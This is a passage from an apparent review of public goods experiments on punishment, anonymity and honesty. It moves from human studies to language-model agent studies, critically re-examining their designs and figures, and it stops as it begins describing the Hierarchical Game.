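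How a punisher is chosen also affects cooperation. In 2011, Baldassarri and Grossman reported a public goods experiment with more than 1,500 Ugandan farmers who belonged to producer groups. In some games, a single monitor, either elected by the farmers or picked by lottery, could punish the others. Contributions were higher with a monitor than without one, and higher still when the farmers had elected the monitor. Elected and randomly picked monitors had the same powers, so the farmers seem to have responded to the monitor's legitimacy as well as to the threat of a fine.

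The Hierarchical Game also has elections, so the human result suggests that agents might treat an elected manager differently from an appointed one. But the farmers came from organisations with leaders and knew from experience what an election means. A language model may have learned something similar from text, but testing this would require comparing how agents treat the two kinds of manager.

When only one person can punish, a free-rider has only one person to win over. In 2017, Muthukrishna and colleagues let players offer bribes to a leader who could punish them, which reduced contributions to the public good by about 25%. A leader who can impose a larger fine can also demand a larger bribe for not imposing it, and giving the leader more power to punish also lowered contributions. Stronger punishment usually increases contributions when bribery is impossible.

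Making the leader's behaviour public helped in some versions of the game, but it reduced contributions further when the leader was weak and the public good brought a low return. One plausible reason is that players who see a leader taking bribes also learn that others are getting away with free-riding.

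## Human experiments on who sees the punishment

In the standard punishment experiment, players who lost tokens learned how many they had lost but not who had taken them, and the rest of the group learned nothing. Some later experiments announced fines to the whole group or hid them even from the people fined, some revealed who had punished, and others made contributions easier or harder to see. Few of these experiments let players make promises, so most of this evidence is about contributions rather than honesty.

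### Hiding the fine

Xiao and Houser's *Punish in public* (2011) compared fines that the whole group heard about with identical fines that only the target heard about. Their 2006 working paper, *Public Implementation Eliminates Detrimental Effects of Punishment on Human Cooperation*, describes 96 students who played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four, with 24 students in each version of the game. Each student started every round with 10 experimental dollars, and each dollar put into the pot paid half a dollar to every group member.

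A computer monitored each round with a 50% chance. In a monitored round, it fined the lowest contributor 1% of their earnings for each dollar they gave below the others' average. If three players gave all 10 of their dollars and the fourth gave nothing, the free-rider earned 25 dollars, compared with 20 if they had also given everything. The fine took 10% of the 25 dollars, or 2.50 dollars, so the expected loss was 1.25 dollars, a quarter of the 5 dollars gained by free-riding.

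Players knew this rule in advance, and in every version they saw a list of the others' contributions without names. The public version added only an announcement that a lowest contributor, who was not named, had lost a certain amount, or that nobody had.

Without fines, contributions fell from about two thirds of the endowment to about one third. With private fines, contributions were lower than without fines in every round and ended at one fifth of the endowment. With public fines, they were higher than without fines in 26 of the 30 rounds. Players gave their whole endowment in 34% of decisions without fines, 27% with public fines and 3% with private fines.

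Xiao and Houser suggest that a small fine can weaken people's own wish to cooperate, and that announcing it counteracts this by reminding everyone of the norm. The announcements may instead have made fines seem more frequent than they were. Xiao and Houser tested this with a fourth version in which the computer monitored every round, and players knew it, but the fines stayed private. Contributions were almost the same as when the computer monitored half the rounds, so a higher perceived chance of a fine probably doesn't explain the difference.

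Each version had only six groups. The claim that public fines stopped contributions from declining also depends on leaving out the first and last five rounds. Across all 30 rounds, contributions declined under public fines too, though more slowly than without fines.

Private fines raised contributions in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, where players could remove most of a free-rider's earnings. Xiao and Houser say their largest fine was about a tenth of the level that had enforced cooperation in other experiments. Publicity may therefore matter most when a fine is too small to deter anyone by itself. In the Hierarchical Game, a manager can impose a fine more than twice the gain from free-riding, so hiding the fine might do less harm.

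Fudenberg and Pathak (2010) hid fines from their targets in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*. They recruited 132 people from Boston-area universities and put them into new groups of four every round. Players saw what the others in their group had contributed and could pay one token to fine any of them three tokens. In the usual version, players learned after each round how much they had lost. In the hidden version, they learned their total losses only after ten rounds and never found out which rounds the fines came from.

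Contributions averaged 60–65% of the endowment when fines were hidden and 35–45% when they were visible, a difference of about 4.3 tokens out of 20. However, contributions varied a lot from session to session:

| Session | Players | Fines | Mean contribution, first ten rounds | Mean contribution, second ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | Visible | 10.1 | – |
| 2 | 20 | Visible | 8.5 | 5.6 |
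| 3 | 24 | Hidden | 14.4 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 24 | Hidden | 10.6 | 13.0 |
| 5 | 20 | Hidden | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| 6 | 20 | Hidden | 8.0 | 9.4 |

Sessions 2 and 6 took place on the same day, and the gap between them was only about 1.7 tokens. With just two sessions of visible fines, the experiment can't show convincingly that hiding fines raises contributions. But it suggests that hiding fines doesn't lower contributions, even when players don't know whether anyone has fined them.

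Players also punished at least as readily when the target wouldn't find out for several rounds. A player who gave 10 tokens less than the others' average lost about 3 more tokens in fines in the visible version and 6.6 more in the hidden one. Players who don't know they've been fined can't respond by contributing more in the next round, so Fudenberg and Pathak conclude that people punish because they enjoy it. They count anger and a desire for retribution as forms of enjoyment.

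They think players kept contributing because they correctly expected free-riders to lose tokens. They also cite Vyrastekova and colleagues (2008), who found a similar result in groups that stayed together.

People don't always fear a punishment just because the rules allow it, though. Sousa (2010), in *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement*, found that a sanctioning system failed to promote cooperation when enforcement was unlikely and free-riders often went unpunished. Fudenberg and Pathak's players had better reason to expect fines. In the hidden sessions, between a quarter and nearly half of them punished someone in an average round, so many could have guessed from their own behaviour that others would punish too.

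### Why people hide their punishing

People often hide that they have punished someone harshly when they can choose what others see. In *To qualify as a social partner, humans hide severe punishment* (Rockenbach and Milinski, 2011), an observer watched people play and later chose partners from among them. Players could pay to hide their contributions and punishments from the observer, and the observer could pay to hide that she was watching. Players hid severe punishment and low contributions, and displayed high contributions.

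Observers chose high contributors and seemed to ignore punishment. The Max Planck Society's *Punishment of egoistic behaviour is not rewarded* also reports that they seldom chose people who had punished others for selfishness. These findings are a problem for the theory that punishers recover their costs by earning a good reputation.

Punishers may even earn a bad reputation. Li and Mifune (2023), in *Punishment in the public goods game is evaluated negatively*, tested whether people judge punishers more kindly for punishing greedy free-riders than for punishing free-riders who feared being exploited. People judged punishers negatively in both cases. Punishers may therefore want anonymity to protect their reputation as well as to avoid retaliation. The manager in the Hierarchical Game could have a similar motive, since it has to win elections.

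### Revealing the punisher

Cooperation broke down when Nikiforakis let players fine their punishers, so anonymity seems to protect people who enforce cooperation. *In Broad Daylight*, by Kamei and Putterman, tests how much this depends on what else players know. In the experiment, 324 students at Brown University played eight versions of the game for 15 rounds in fixed groups of four.

In two versions, nobody learned who had punished whom. In three, players learned only who had punished them. In the other three, they learned who had punished anyone in the group. Some versions added a second punishment stage right after the first, so that players could respond at once, while others made them wait until they had contributed again in the next round. Several versions also displayed how group members had behaved in earlier rounds. Players' labels changed every round in the first four rows below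 and stayed fixed in the last four:

| Whose punishers players could identify | When they could respond | Past behaviour displayed | Mean contribution (of 20) | Mean earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | – | No | 14.5 | 26.6 |
| Their own | Next round | Last round only | 16.5 | 28.0 |
| Their own | Same round | No | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| Their own | Same round | Yes | 13.7 | 26.6 |
| Nobody's | – | No | 14.0 | 25.5 |
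| Everyone's | Next round | Yes | 16.7 | 28.3 |
| Everyone's | Same round | No | 14.9 | 26.4 |
| Everyone's | Same round | Yes | 18.3 | 29.5 |

Contributions were lowest when players knew only their own punishers and could retaliate immediately, a version that closely resembles that of Nikiforakis. However, the difference from the matching anonymous version was statistically weak. When players had to wait until the next round to retaliate, they contributed an average of 16.5 tokens instead of 10.3.

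The average was highest in the version where everyone could see all past punishment and respond in the same round. It was 4.3 tokens higher than in the matching anonymous version, a statistically significant difference. None of the other four versions that revealed punishers differed significantly from its anonymous counterpart.

Players with full information retaliated more selectively. In the most successful version, they retaliated after only 5.6% of fines from someone who had contributed more than they had. For each point received, they returned about 15 times as many points for antisocial fines as for deserved ones. Where contributions were lowest, they returned fewer points for antisocial fines than for deserved ones. There were too few cases to test these ratios reliably.

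Other group members rarely punished unfair punishers or people who hadn't punished. Kamei and Putterman suspect that seeing the whole pattern of fines helped players agree on what deserved punishment. But the versions with full information also kept labels fixed and let players fine anyone in the group, so the benefit may not come only from revealing who punished.

Antisocial punishment didn't clearly rise or fall when punishers became identifiable. It made up 15% and 17% of the cost of first-stage punishment in the two anonymous versions, and between 10% and 21% in the other six.

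Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) found no antisocial punishment in the first stage of a game with several possible punishment stages. They think antisocial punishment in ordinary experiments comes mostly from players who expect to be fined and retaliate in advance because they won't get a chance to later. That may explain part of the antisocial punishment, but Kamei and Putterman's players sometimes fined contributors even when they could have waited for a second stage.

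In Kamei and Putterman's experiment, many players also apparently waited to punish until nobody could trace the fine to them. In the version that revealed all first-stage punishers but displayed no past behaviour, players never learned who had punished them in the second stage. First-stage punishment there cost the group 0.74 tokens per player per round, compared with 2.91 in the matching anonymous version. Second-stage punishment cost another 1.87, which brought the total to 2.61.

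Outside the laboratory, a person who confronts a stranger can't stay anonymous. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, found that people in real encounters didn't punish serious violations more than minor ones. They feared retaliation more when the violation was more serious, and this fear may protect the worst offenders.

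### Hiding contributors or misreporting what they gave

Punishers need to know who contributed what. *Self governance in noisy social dilemmas* summarises experiments by Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) and by Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in which players had imperfect information about contributions. Players punished the wrong people much more, and the option to punish helped cooperation less or even harmed it.

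In Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, players sometimes saw a false report that a contributor had given nothing. More severe punishment raised net earnings when reports were accurate. With inaccurate reports, ordinary punishment lowered earnings even in the long run. Severe punishment increased cooperation in that case, but the cost of punishing offset the gain, so earnings only returned to roughly their level without punishment.

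*Punishment Cannot Sustain Cooperation in a Public Good Game with Free-Rider Anonymity* concludes that punishment fails to sustain cooperation when others can't identify the free-riders. Fehr and Gächter's contributors were also anonymous, but players could still fine whoever had made a particular contribution. Punishment can apparently work without names if players can direct their fines at the free-riders.

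The manager in the Hierarchical Game sees every contribution accurately, so hiding who imposed a fine doesn't cause the wrong worker to be fined. But a worker who gets no explanation may think the fine was a mistake. Anonymous punishment could therefore cause some of the same problems as noisy monitoring.

People may contribute more, even without fines, when group members can see who contributed. In 2004, Andreoni and Petrie showed players photographs of their group members. Contributions rose most when players could also see how much each person had given.

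A much weaker form of exposure is a picture that reminds people of being watched. In 2006, Bateson, Nettle and Roberts alternated pictures of eyes and flowers above an honesty box in a university coffee room. People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in the weeks with eyes as in the weeks with flowers. Many researchers took this as evidence that even a false sense of being watched makes people more cooperative.

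In 2017, however, Northover and colleagues combined many such experiments in two meta-analyses and found that artificial signs of surveillance did not increase how much people gave or how likely they were to give anything. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Dear, Dutton and Fox did find that pictures of eyes reduced antisocial behaviour such as littering and theft. The effect on generosity therefore looks doubtful, though the effect on rule-breaking may be real. Both results are weak evidence about actual exposure, because nobody learns from a picture of eyes who free-rode.

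### Announced and actual contributions

Experimenters can measure broken promises only if players say what they will give before they give it. In *Liar, Liar*, Wilson and Sell (1997) studied such announcements, along with information about players' past behaviour, in a repeated public goods game. Players could announce only numbers, and the announcements did little to increase cooperation, as in the later experiment by Bochet, Page and Putterman.

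Announcements may work better when others can check them. *The Value of Non-Binding Announcements in Public Goods Experiments* (2004) reports that announcing planned contributions increased cooperation, even though players had an incentive to overstate what they would give. Cooperation increased especially when players saw each person's announcement and actual contribution after every round.

Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2011), in *Announcement, observation and honesty in the voluntary contributions game*, varied whether players had to announce a contribution and whether others could see what they gave. Contributions rose significantly when players both had to make announcements and had their decisions made public. Announcements were also more honest when others could see the contributions. High contributors told the truth more often, and players were more honest in response to others'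 honesty.

This is a human precedent for the idea that public exposure keeps agents honest when punishment in the Hierarchical Game is transparent, whether or not knowing who fined them also affects their behavior.

Bracht and Feltovich (2009) found a similar result in a trust game, where one player risks money on another's willingness to share it. Cooperation rose substantially when the first player could see the other's previous decision, but messages alone had little effect.

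Punishment can also reduce lying when players fine each other for it. In *Not just babble*, players announced possible contributions, and in some versions they could also send written promises to give specific amounts. Players paid to punish people whose announcements proved misleading, and the threat of punishment reduced false announcements and promises. Adding announcements to a game with punishment could also raise earnings, because players could warn each other for free instead of paying for fines.

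The experiment also distinguishes between announcing what one might give and committing to give it. Seyedin and colleagues blur this distinction when they count a vague but enthusiastic message as a promise of a particular amount. Someone who gives less than they promised in writing has clearly broken their word, but someone who gives less than a "possible" contribution may have changed their mind.

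None of these experiments tests whether knowing who punished them changes how often players break promises. Denant-Boemont and colleagues changed who could see contributions, and *Not just babble* concerns the threat of punishment. Kamei and Putterman varied what players knew about punishers, but their players made no promises. A human test of the claim about anonymous punishment would have to let players make promises and vary only whether a fined player learns who imposed the fine, keeping the fines and the information about contributions the same.

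## Experiments in which agents can punish each other

Among people, the option to fine free-riders usually raises contributions. Teo gave the same option to groups of language-model agents, and their contributions fell slightly. Other researchers report that agents contribute almost everything in groups with sanctions, or do better once they can punish, but most of these experiments can't show that punishment was the cause.

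### The same game with and without punishment

Teo followed the rules of Herrmann and colleagues. Four agents played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, with or without a punishment stage. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target. The punishment prompt said that targets would not know who had punished them.

The agents ran on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size). Mean contributions in the last round were:

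| Version of the game | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without punishment | 9.78 | 12.99 | 11.45 | 15.56 | 12.47 | 8.01 | 3.0 |
| With punishment | 9.53 | 10.79 | 9.12 | 13.59 | 10.29 | 7.50 | 15.2 |
| Change | −0.25 | −2.20 | −2.32 | −1.97 | −2.18 | −0.51 | about +12 |

Part of the gap between agents and people comes from how they play without punishment. People usually start by contributing about half their tokens and give less as the game goes on, so punishment can help by preventing that decline. Teo's agents mostly held their contributions steady or raised them, which left less room for punishment to help. But they still ended 4 to 12 tokens short of the maximum, and punishment lowered their contributions.

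A simpler explanation may be that the agents didn't know anyone could fine them when they decided how much to give. Teo writes that the appendix reproduces every prompt exactly. The contribution prompts there describe the pot, the number of rounds, the others' past contributions and the agent's own past earnings, but don't mention punishment. This explanation assumes that nothing is missing from the appendix. Fehr and Gächter's students knew they could be fined, and the threat alone raised their contributions.

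Teo's agents could at most have noticed that they had earned less than the payoff rule implied, and only if the earnings in their prompts included fines. That would be close to the anonymous condition of the Hierarchical Game, where a worker sees a loss but not who imposed it or why. Teo's result is therefore weak evidence about the threat of punishment, because the agents may never have known they could be punished.

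Teo also tested whether the word "punishment" was putting the agents off. Four versions of the punishment prompt used different names for the same sanction, and the figures with punishment in the table above come from the "deduction" version. These are the last-round contributions for the four sizes that Teo tested with every name:

| Model size | No punishment stage | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
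|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

The harsher words did not consistently lower contributions, so Teo attributes the fall to the economic cost of the sanction. However, the name sometimes affected contributions more than adding the punishment stage did. For the 14B model, contributions differed by almost 5 tokens between "points" and "punishment", while adding the stage under the name "deduction" lowered them by only about 2. For the 7B model, contributions were slightly higher in the "fee" version than in the game without punishment.

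Teo gives no margins of error for these averages, so some of the differences may be due to chance. It seems safest to conclude that punishment did not raise contributions nearly as much in these models as it does in humans. It is less certain whether punishment lowered the models' contributions.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports a second experiment with almost the same game, including the same return on contributions and the same price for punishment. The experiment ran twelve open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in groups of four. In the first round, eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people do, but no model matched people's contributions at the end. Teo also found that agents can start a public goods game much as people do and then diverge from them.

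### Whom the agents punished

Punishment can only discourage free-riding if free-riders receive more of it than contributors. Teo measured this with a slope that shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed. A negative slope means that low contributors received more punishment, and a positive slope means that high contributors did. Teo also measured retaliation, as the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next:

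| Measure | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, first round | 0.13 | 1.41 | 0.01 | −0.54 | 1.04 | −0.30 |
| Slope, all rounds | 0.07 | 0.62 | −0.01 | 0.54 | 0.41 | −0.25 |
| Correlation for retaliation | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

With the 1.5B model, an agent that gave 10 tokens more than another received about 6 more units of punishment. Teo compares this to the antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues found in some cities. The comparison is loose because punishment counts as antisocial only when the target gave at least as much as the punisher, and this figure doesn't account for what the punisher gave. Still, punishing the largest contributors most gives everyone in the group a reason to contribute less.

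The largest model, by contrast, mostly punished low contributors. Its contributions didn't rise either, as one would expect if the agents deciding how much to give didn't know about the fines.

Among people, revenge is a likely motive for some antisocial punishment. Teo found almost no link between being punished and punishing in the next round, and concludes that the agents don't plan retaliation between rounds. But the punishment prompt in the appendix contains only the current round's contributions. Because the agents had no record of being fined, the experiment would have found no retaliation even in a model inclined to it.

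Teo also argues that antisocial punishment was a reflex, because in the cases where it was strongest, it was already present in the first round. This is true of the 1.5B and 14B models, but the 7B model punished low contributors in the first round and high contributors over the game as a whole.

Small models may have made a cruder mistake. The prompt lists each member's contribution and asks for a number from 0 to 10 for each member, so a weak model might give larger numbers to members who contributed more, without treating the numbers as punishment. An experimenter could check this by asking the same models to assign rewards in the same format. If high contributors received more points in both tasks, the models would be matching numbers to contributions rather than deciding whom to punish.

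Teo warns that the slopes need replication, because they changed direction between model sizes and moved substantially between wordings. Teo also warns that the agents may have punished more than the data show, because the program that read their replies recorded a zero whenever it couldn't find a number. Teo thinks this hardly affects the slopes and correlations. But if the false zeros occurred at random, they would pull both towards zero, and the true patterns could be stronger than those in the table.

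### Agents with a record of past punishment

Madmoun and Lahlou gave their agents more information. They described punishment in the prompt before the agents chose their contributions, included a history of all players' contributions and punishments, and asked the agents to reason step by step. Each group combined Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. The groups played ten rounds with the same multiplier and three-for-one punishment used with many human groups.

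The agents' explanations show reasoning that Teo's prompts did not allow. A DeepSeek agent wanted to punish a player who gave 10 tokens when others gave 12 to 15, because losing 1 token to take 3 from that player seemed a good investment. A Mixtral agent decided not to punish because it might start a cycle of retaliation. A Qwen agent contributed nothing in the last round of one game, explaining that the game was ending and that others had fined it heavily although it had given about the average amount.

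The last explanation resembles the human pattern in which fining the wrong people discourages contributions. But it comes from a few examples that Madmoun and Lahlou selected, and they didn't count how often agents punished high or low contributors.

Without messages, punishment seems to have reduced each agent's earnings by about 73 tokens over the game. The agents contributed 48% of their tokens, which should have brought them to about 258 each, but they ended with an average of 184.4. That is less than the 200 each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. This ten-round game was not run without punishment, so it is unknown whether the fines increased cooperation.

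The finding described earlier, that one-word messages raised contributions but cut earnings, also has a problem. Madmoun and Lahlou repeated the test with a multiplier of 4 and report that agents with messages contributed everything and earned 480 tokens each, which they call optimal. But under those rules each player would earn 80 tokens a round, which comes to 480 after six rounds and 800 after the full ten.

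If the games with messages lasted only six rounds, the original comparison is reversed, because agents would have earned about 21 tokens per round with messages (127.5 in total) and 18 without. Punishment would then have cost each player about 7 tokens per round in both versions. The numbers fit this explanation well, but a reporting error could also have produced them. Either way, the claim that signalling cooperation made agents worse off needs checking against the original data.

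With a multiplier of 4 and four players, each contributed token returns exactly one token to its contributor, so a player gains nothing by free-riding. Full cooperation in that version therefore doesn't show that messages can overcome a conflict between self-interest and the group's interest.

### Agents that can leave the group

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. At the start of each round, each agent chose to join a group with sanctions or one without, and then shared a pot only with the other members of that group. In the sanctioning group, an agent could spend 1 token to take 3 from another member or to give another member 1.

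The design follows the 2006 human experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, in which players gradually moved to the sanctioning group. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a long chain of thought before answering. They tested one of these, OpenAI's o3-mini, at three levels of reasoning effort:

| Players | Mean contribution | Chose sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Earnings per round |
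|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 92.9% in final rounds | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
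| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% | 39.8 |

Most rows average five runs, but o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort were each run only once because of the cost. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone cooperated fully and nobody punished, and 40 if nobody contributed or punished. The o1-mini agents earned slightly less than 40.

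Punishment can drive a player away, as it did with one o1-mini agent. In the first round the agent joined the sanctioning group, contributed 10 tokens and finished with about −10.7 because others punished it. In the second round it moved to the other group, contributed nothing and made a profit. It was still there and contributing nothing in the tenth round, and it explained that no mechanism in that group enforced cooperation. If it had been unable to switch groups, the same punishment might have raised its contribution.

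This freedom to move makes the results hard to interpret. In the o3-mini run at high effort, agents chose the group without sanctions in 29.5% of decisions and gave 5 tokens or fewer in the same percentage. The two figures are also close for o1-preview (52.4% and 51.4%) and o1-mini (72.0% and 69.3%). Agents apparently contributed in the sanctioning group and free-rode outside it, as the explanations from o1-preview also suggest.

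The threat of punishment may have made members of the sanctioning group contribute. But there may also have been self-selection, with agents that already meant to free-ride choosing the group where they could do so without being punished. Both explanations fit the same totals, so separating them would require assigning agents to the groups at random.

Sanctions aren't always necessary for cooperation. GPT-4o-mini agents chose the group without sanctions in 41% of decisions, yet they never gave 5 tokens or fewer. Llama-3.3-70B contributed nearly the same amount when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues weakened punishment so that it removed only 1 token (18.8), or tripled its cost (18.5). Each figure comes from a single run, but neither suggests that the threat of fines kept Llama's contributions high.

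The choice of group also changed the incentive to contribute, because members divided the pot only among themselves. For each token contributed, an agent got back 1.6 tokens divided by the number of members, which is about 0.23 tokens in a group of seven and 0.8 in a group of two. An agent alone in a group got back all 1.6, so it should contribute everything out of self-interest, as one o1-preview agent worked out in round 14. A high contribution from an agent alone in its group is therefore not a sign of cooperation.

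The tokens for sanctions could have created another difference. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues write that each member of the sanctioning group received an extra 20 tokens for punishing and rewarding, and could keep whatever it didn't spend. Their alternative prompts, which retell the game as a community project, also offer these tokens only to that group. If agents outside it had received nothing, joining would have been worth 20 tokens a round, and we could learn little about sanctions from the group's popularity.

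The game's records show that both groups received the extra tokens. A sample record lists 20 tokens from the second stage for an agent in the group without sanctions, and o1-preview agents in that group earned 40 tokens after contributing nothing. o1-mini's average of 39.8 tokens per round confirms this, because its contributions and choices of group could have produced at most about 28.8 if only the sanctioning group had received the extra tokens.

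So the extra tokens didn't make the sanctioning group richer. It is less clear what the agents believed, because the published main prompt leaves out the description of the second stage. If that description resembled the one in the community-project version, agents might at first have joined the group for tokens they would have received anyway, though they could have learned otherwise from the records of earlier rounds.

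### Why agents mostly gave rewards

People in the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas every model in the table rewarded more often than it punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the successful models reached human levels of cooperation by a different method, and doubt whether these models understand deterrence.

The ratio is a poor measure of that understanding because it depends on how many free-riders the agents meet. No agent in the Llama groups ever gave 5 tokens or fewer, so those agents had little reason to punish. The o1-mini agents often free-rode, but mostly in the other group, where punishment wasn't possible. People may have punished more only because they met more free-riders.

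GPT-4o is a better example of reluctance to punish. Its agents gave fewer than 15 tokens in almost half of their decisions, so there were many below-average contributors to punish, but the agents hardly punished anyone. An experimenter could test this reluctance directly by placing a scripted free-rider in each group and counting how many agents pay to punish it.

In this game, a reward moves 1 token from one agent to another, so if everyone rewards everyone equally, nobody ends up richer. Llama agents did roughly this in later rounds. One explained that all members had contributed fully, so it would reward them all equally to keep the atmosphere cooperative. Such rewards leave the group's total unchanged, while each token spent on punishment reduces it by 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target.

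In the run of o3-mini at high effort, contributions should have produced about 47.5 tokens per agent per round, but the agents earned only 37. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so punishment probably caused most of the shortfall. The agents would have earned more if nobody had contributed or punished.

The agents' stated reasons may partly explain why they held back. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o categorize the explanations. Among models whose cooperation grew over time, 31% of explanations for sanctioning decisions mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment, and 35% mentioned moral considerations. A model's explanation may not reflect what caused its decision, but concern about retaliation also appeared in Madmoun and Lahlou's game, where agents could not give rewards.

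### Punishment over several generations

An earlier experiment seemed to show that one model could use punishment well. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) used a donor game, in which players help one partner at a time instead of paying into a shared pot. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

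Twelve copies of a model each started with 10 units. In every round, the program paired them at random. One member of each pair decided how much to give, and the other received twice that amount. The pairs then changed, and donors became recipients. Donors could see how much their partner had last given, how much that partner's recipient had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds. This let them refuse to help someone who had been selfish.

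Before playing, each agent wrote a short strategy. After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most units survived, and six new ones replaced the rest. The new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then adapted those strategies into their own. This continued for ten generations, and the experimenters ran the process five times for each model. Since recipients in the last round had an advantage, each generation played the game twice, with the last-round roles reversed the second time, and survival depended on each agent's average across the two games.

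Vallinder and Hughes measured cooperation by how many units the agents held at the end of the game. If every donor gives everything, the average holding is 15 units after the first round and doubles in each of the next eleven, reaching 30,720. Small differences in generosity therefore produce very large differences in the score.

Even without punishment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over the generations in three of its five runs. The first generation in those runs gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of its units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group's initial giving must be above some threshold to keep its members from becoming mutually selfish.

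Vallinder and Hughes then let donors spend units to remove twice as many from the recipient. Claude's average score rose substantially, Gemini's fell substantially and GPT-4o's hardly changed. In a 2025 conference summary with the same title, they write that only Claude was able to use punishment to increase cooperation further.

But Claude agents almost never punished anyone. They used punishment in 0.06% of encounters, compared with 1.65% for GPT-4o agents and 14.29% for Gemini agents. Five runs of ten generations contain about 7,200 encounters, so Claude agents punished roughly four times in the whole experiment and Gemini agents about a thousand times. Vallinder and Hughes attribute Gemini's losses to this overuse.

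Four punishments can't have disciplined many free-riders. The possibility of punishment may have been enough, as Fehr and Gächter found with people, especially since agents read in the prompt that others might punish them too. The extra text may also have raised the first donations slightly, pushing more runs over the threshold. Or Claude may have had luckier starts. Its results varied widely, and each version had only five runs.

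Running many more games could separate the first two explanations from chance. Comparing the first generation's opening donations in both versions would also help, because the agents make those donations before anyone is punished.

### Why the results differ

The four experiments gave agents different ways to respond to punishment and different information about it:

| Experiment | Could agents avoid punishment by leaving? | What agents could learn about past punishment | Comparison without punishment |
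|---|---|---|---|
| Teo | No | At most, a fall in their own earnings | The same game in separate groups |
| Madmoun and Lahlou | No | The history of punishments by all players | None |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Yes, every round | Each agent's totals, under changing labels | A group that agents chose for themselves |
| Vallinder and Hughes | No | Unclear, since the printed example lists only donations | The same game in separate runs |

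The experiments also used different models, but that can't be the whole explanation, because two models played in both. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game with a choice of groups, Llama-3.3-70B contributed 94% of its tokens and DeepSeek-V3 72%. Madmoun and Lahlou's mixed groups, which included both models, contributed only 48% on average when they couldn't send messages. Madmoun and Lahlou told their agents to maximise their own scores, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave theirs no goal. In Madmoun and Lahlou's game, Llama and DeepSeek also played with two other models and couldn't give rewards.

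GPT-4o's behaviour changed even more between games. It never free-rode in the public goods game, but in the donor game successive generations of its agents became steadily less generous. The donor game prompt told agents to maximise their units and said that only the best-performing half would survive. This gave them a reason to stay ahead of the others that the public goods prompts don't provide.

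Lessons from earlier games also affect how much agents earn when they can punish each other. Madmoun and Lahlou had some agents play simpler games before the one with punishment, and had another model write lessons from those games. The lessons were mostly warnings that cooperation collapses. Under the same punishment rules, agents that read these lessons earned an average of 154 tokens, agents that played the same earlier games but read only neutral advice earned 251, and agents with no earlier games earned 212.

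Selection over generations adds a form of learning that the other experiments lack. Each new agent in the donor game reads which strategies earned the most, so a rule that works can spread even if no agent discovers why it works. A bad rule can spread the same way, and a small difference in the first generation can grow over the next nine. Claude's higher scores with punishment therefore came from populations that changed over ten generations, while Teo's lower contributions came from groups that never passed anything on.

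## Experiments in which a manager can punish agents

Teo found no gain in contributions when agents could fine each other. Seyedin and colleagues instead gave a single manager the power to punish, and reported much larger effects. Groups of xAI's Grok 3 cooperated in 16% of decisions without a manager and in 100% with one. Groups of Alibaba's Qwen Plus went from 0% to between 56% and 76%. Most of this rise probably came from letting the agents talk, because only the groups with a manager could send messages.

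### A round of the Hierarchical Game

Seyedin and colleagues ran the game in June 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. Some of these, such as GPT-4o, already had successors. In most of the twelve experiments, five copies of one model played 20 rounds.

In the full version, each agent can start a round by sending one message to everyone and one private message to a single agent. All five agents, including the manager, then choose their contributions. Only the manager sees how much each agent gave. In addition to the 10 tokens for punishment, it has 10 to spend on rewards, at the same three-for-one rate.

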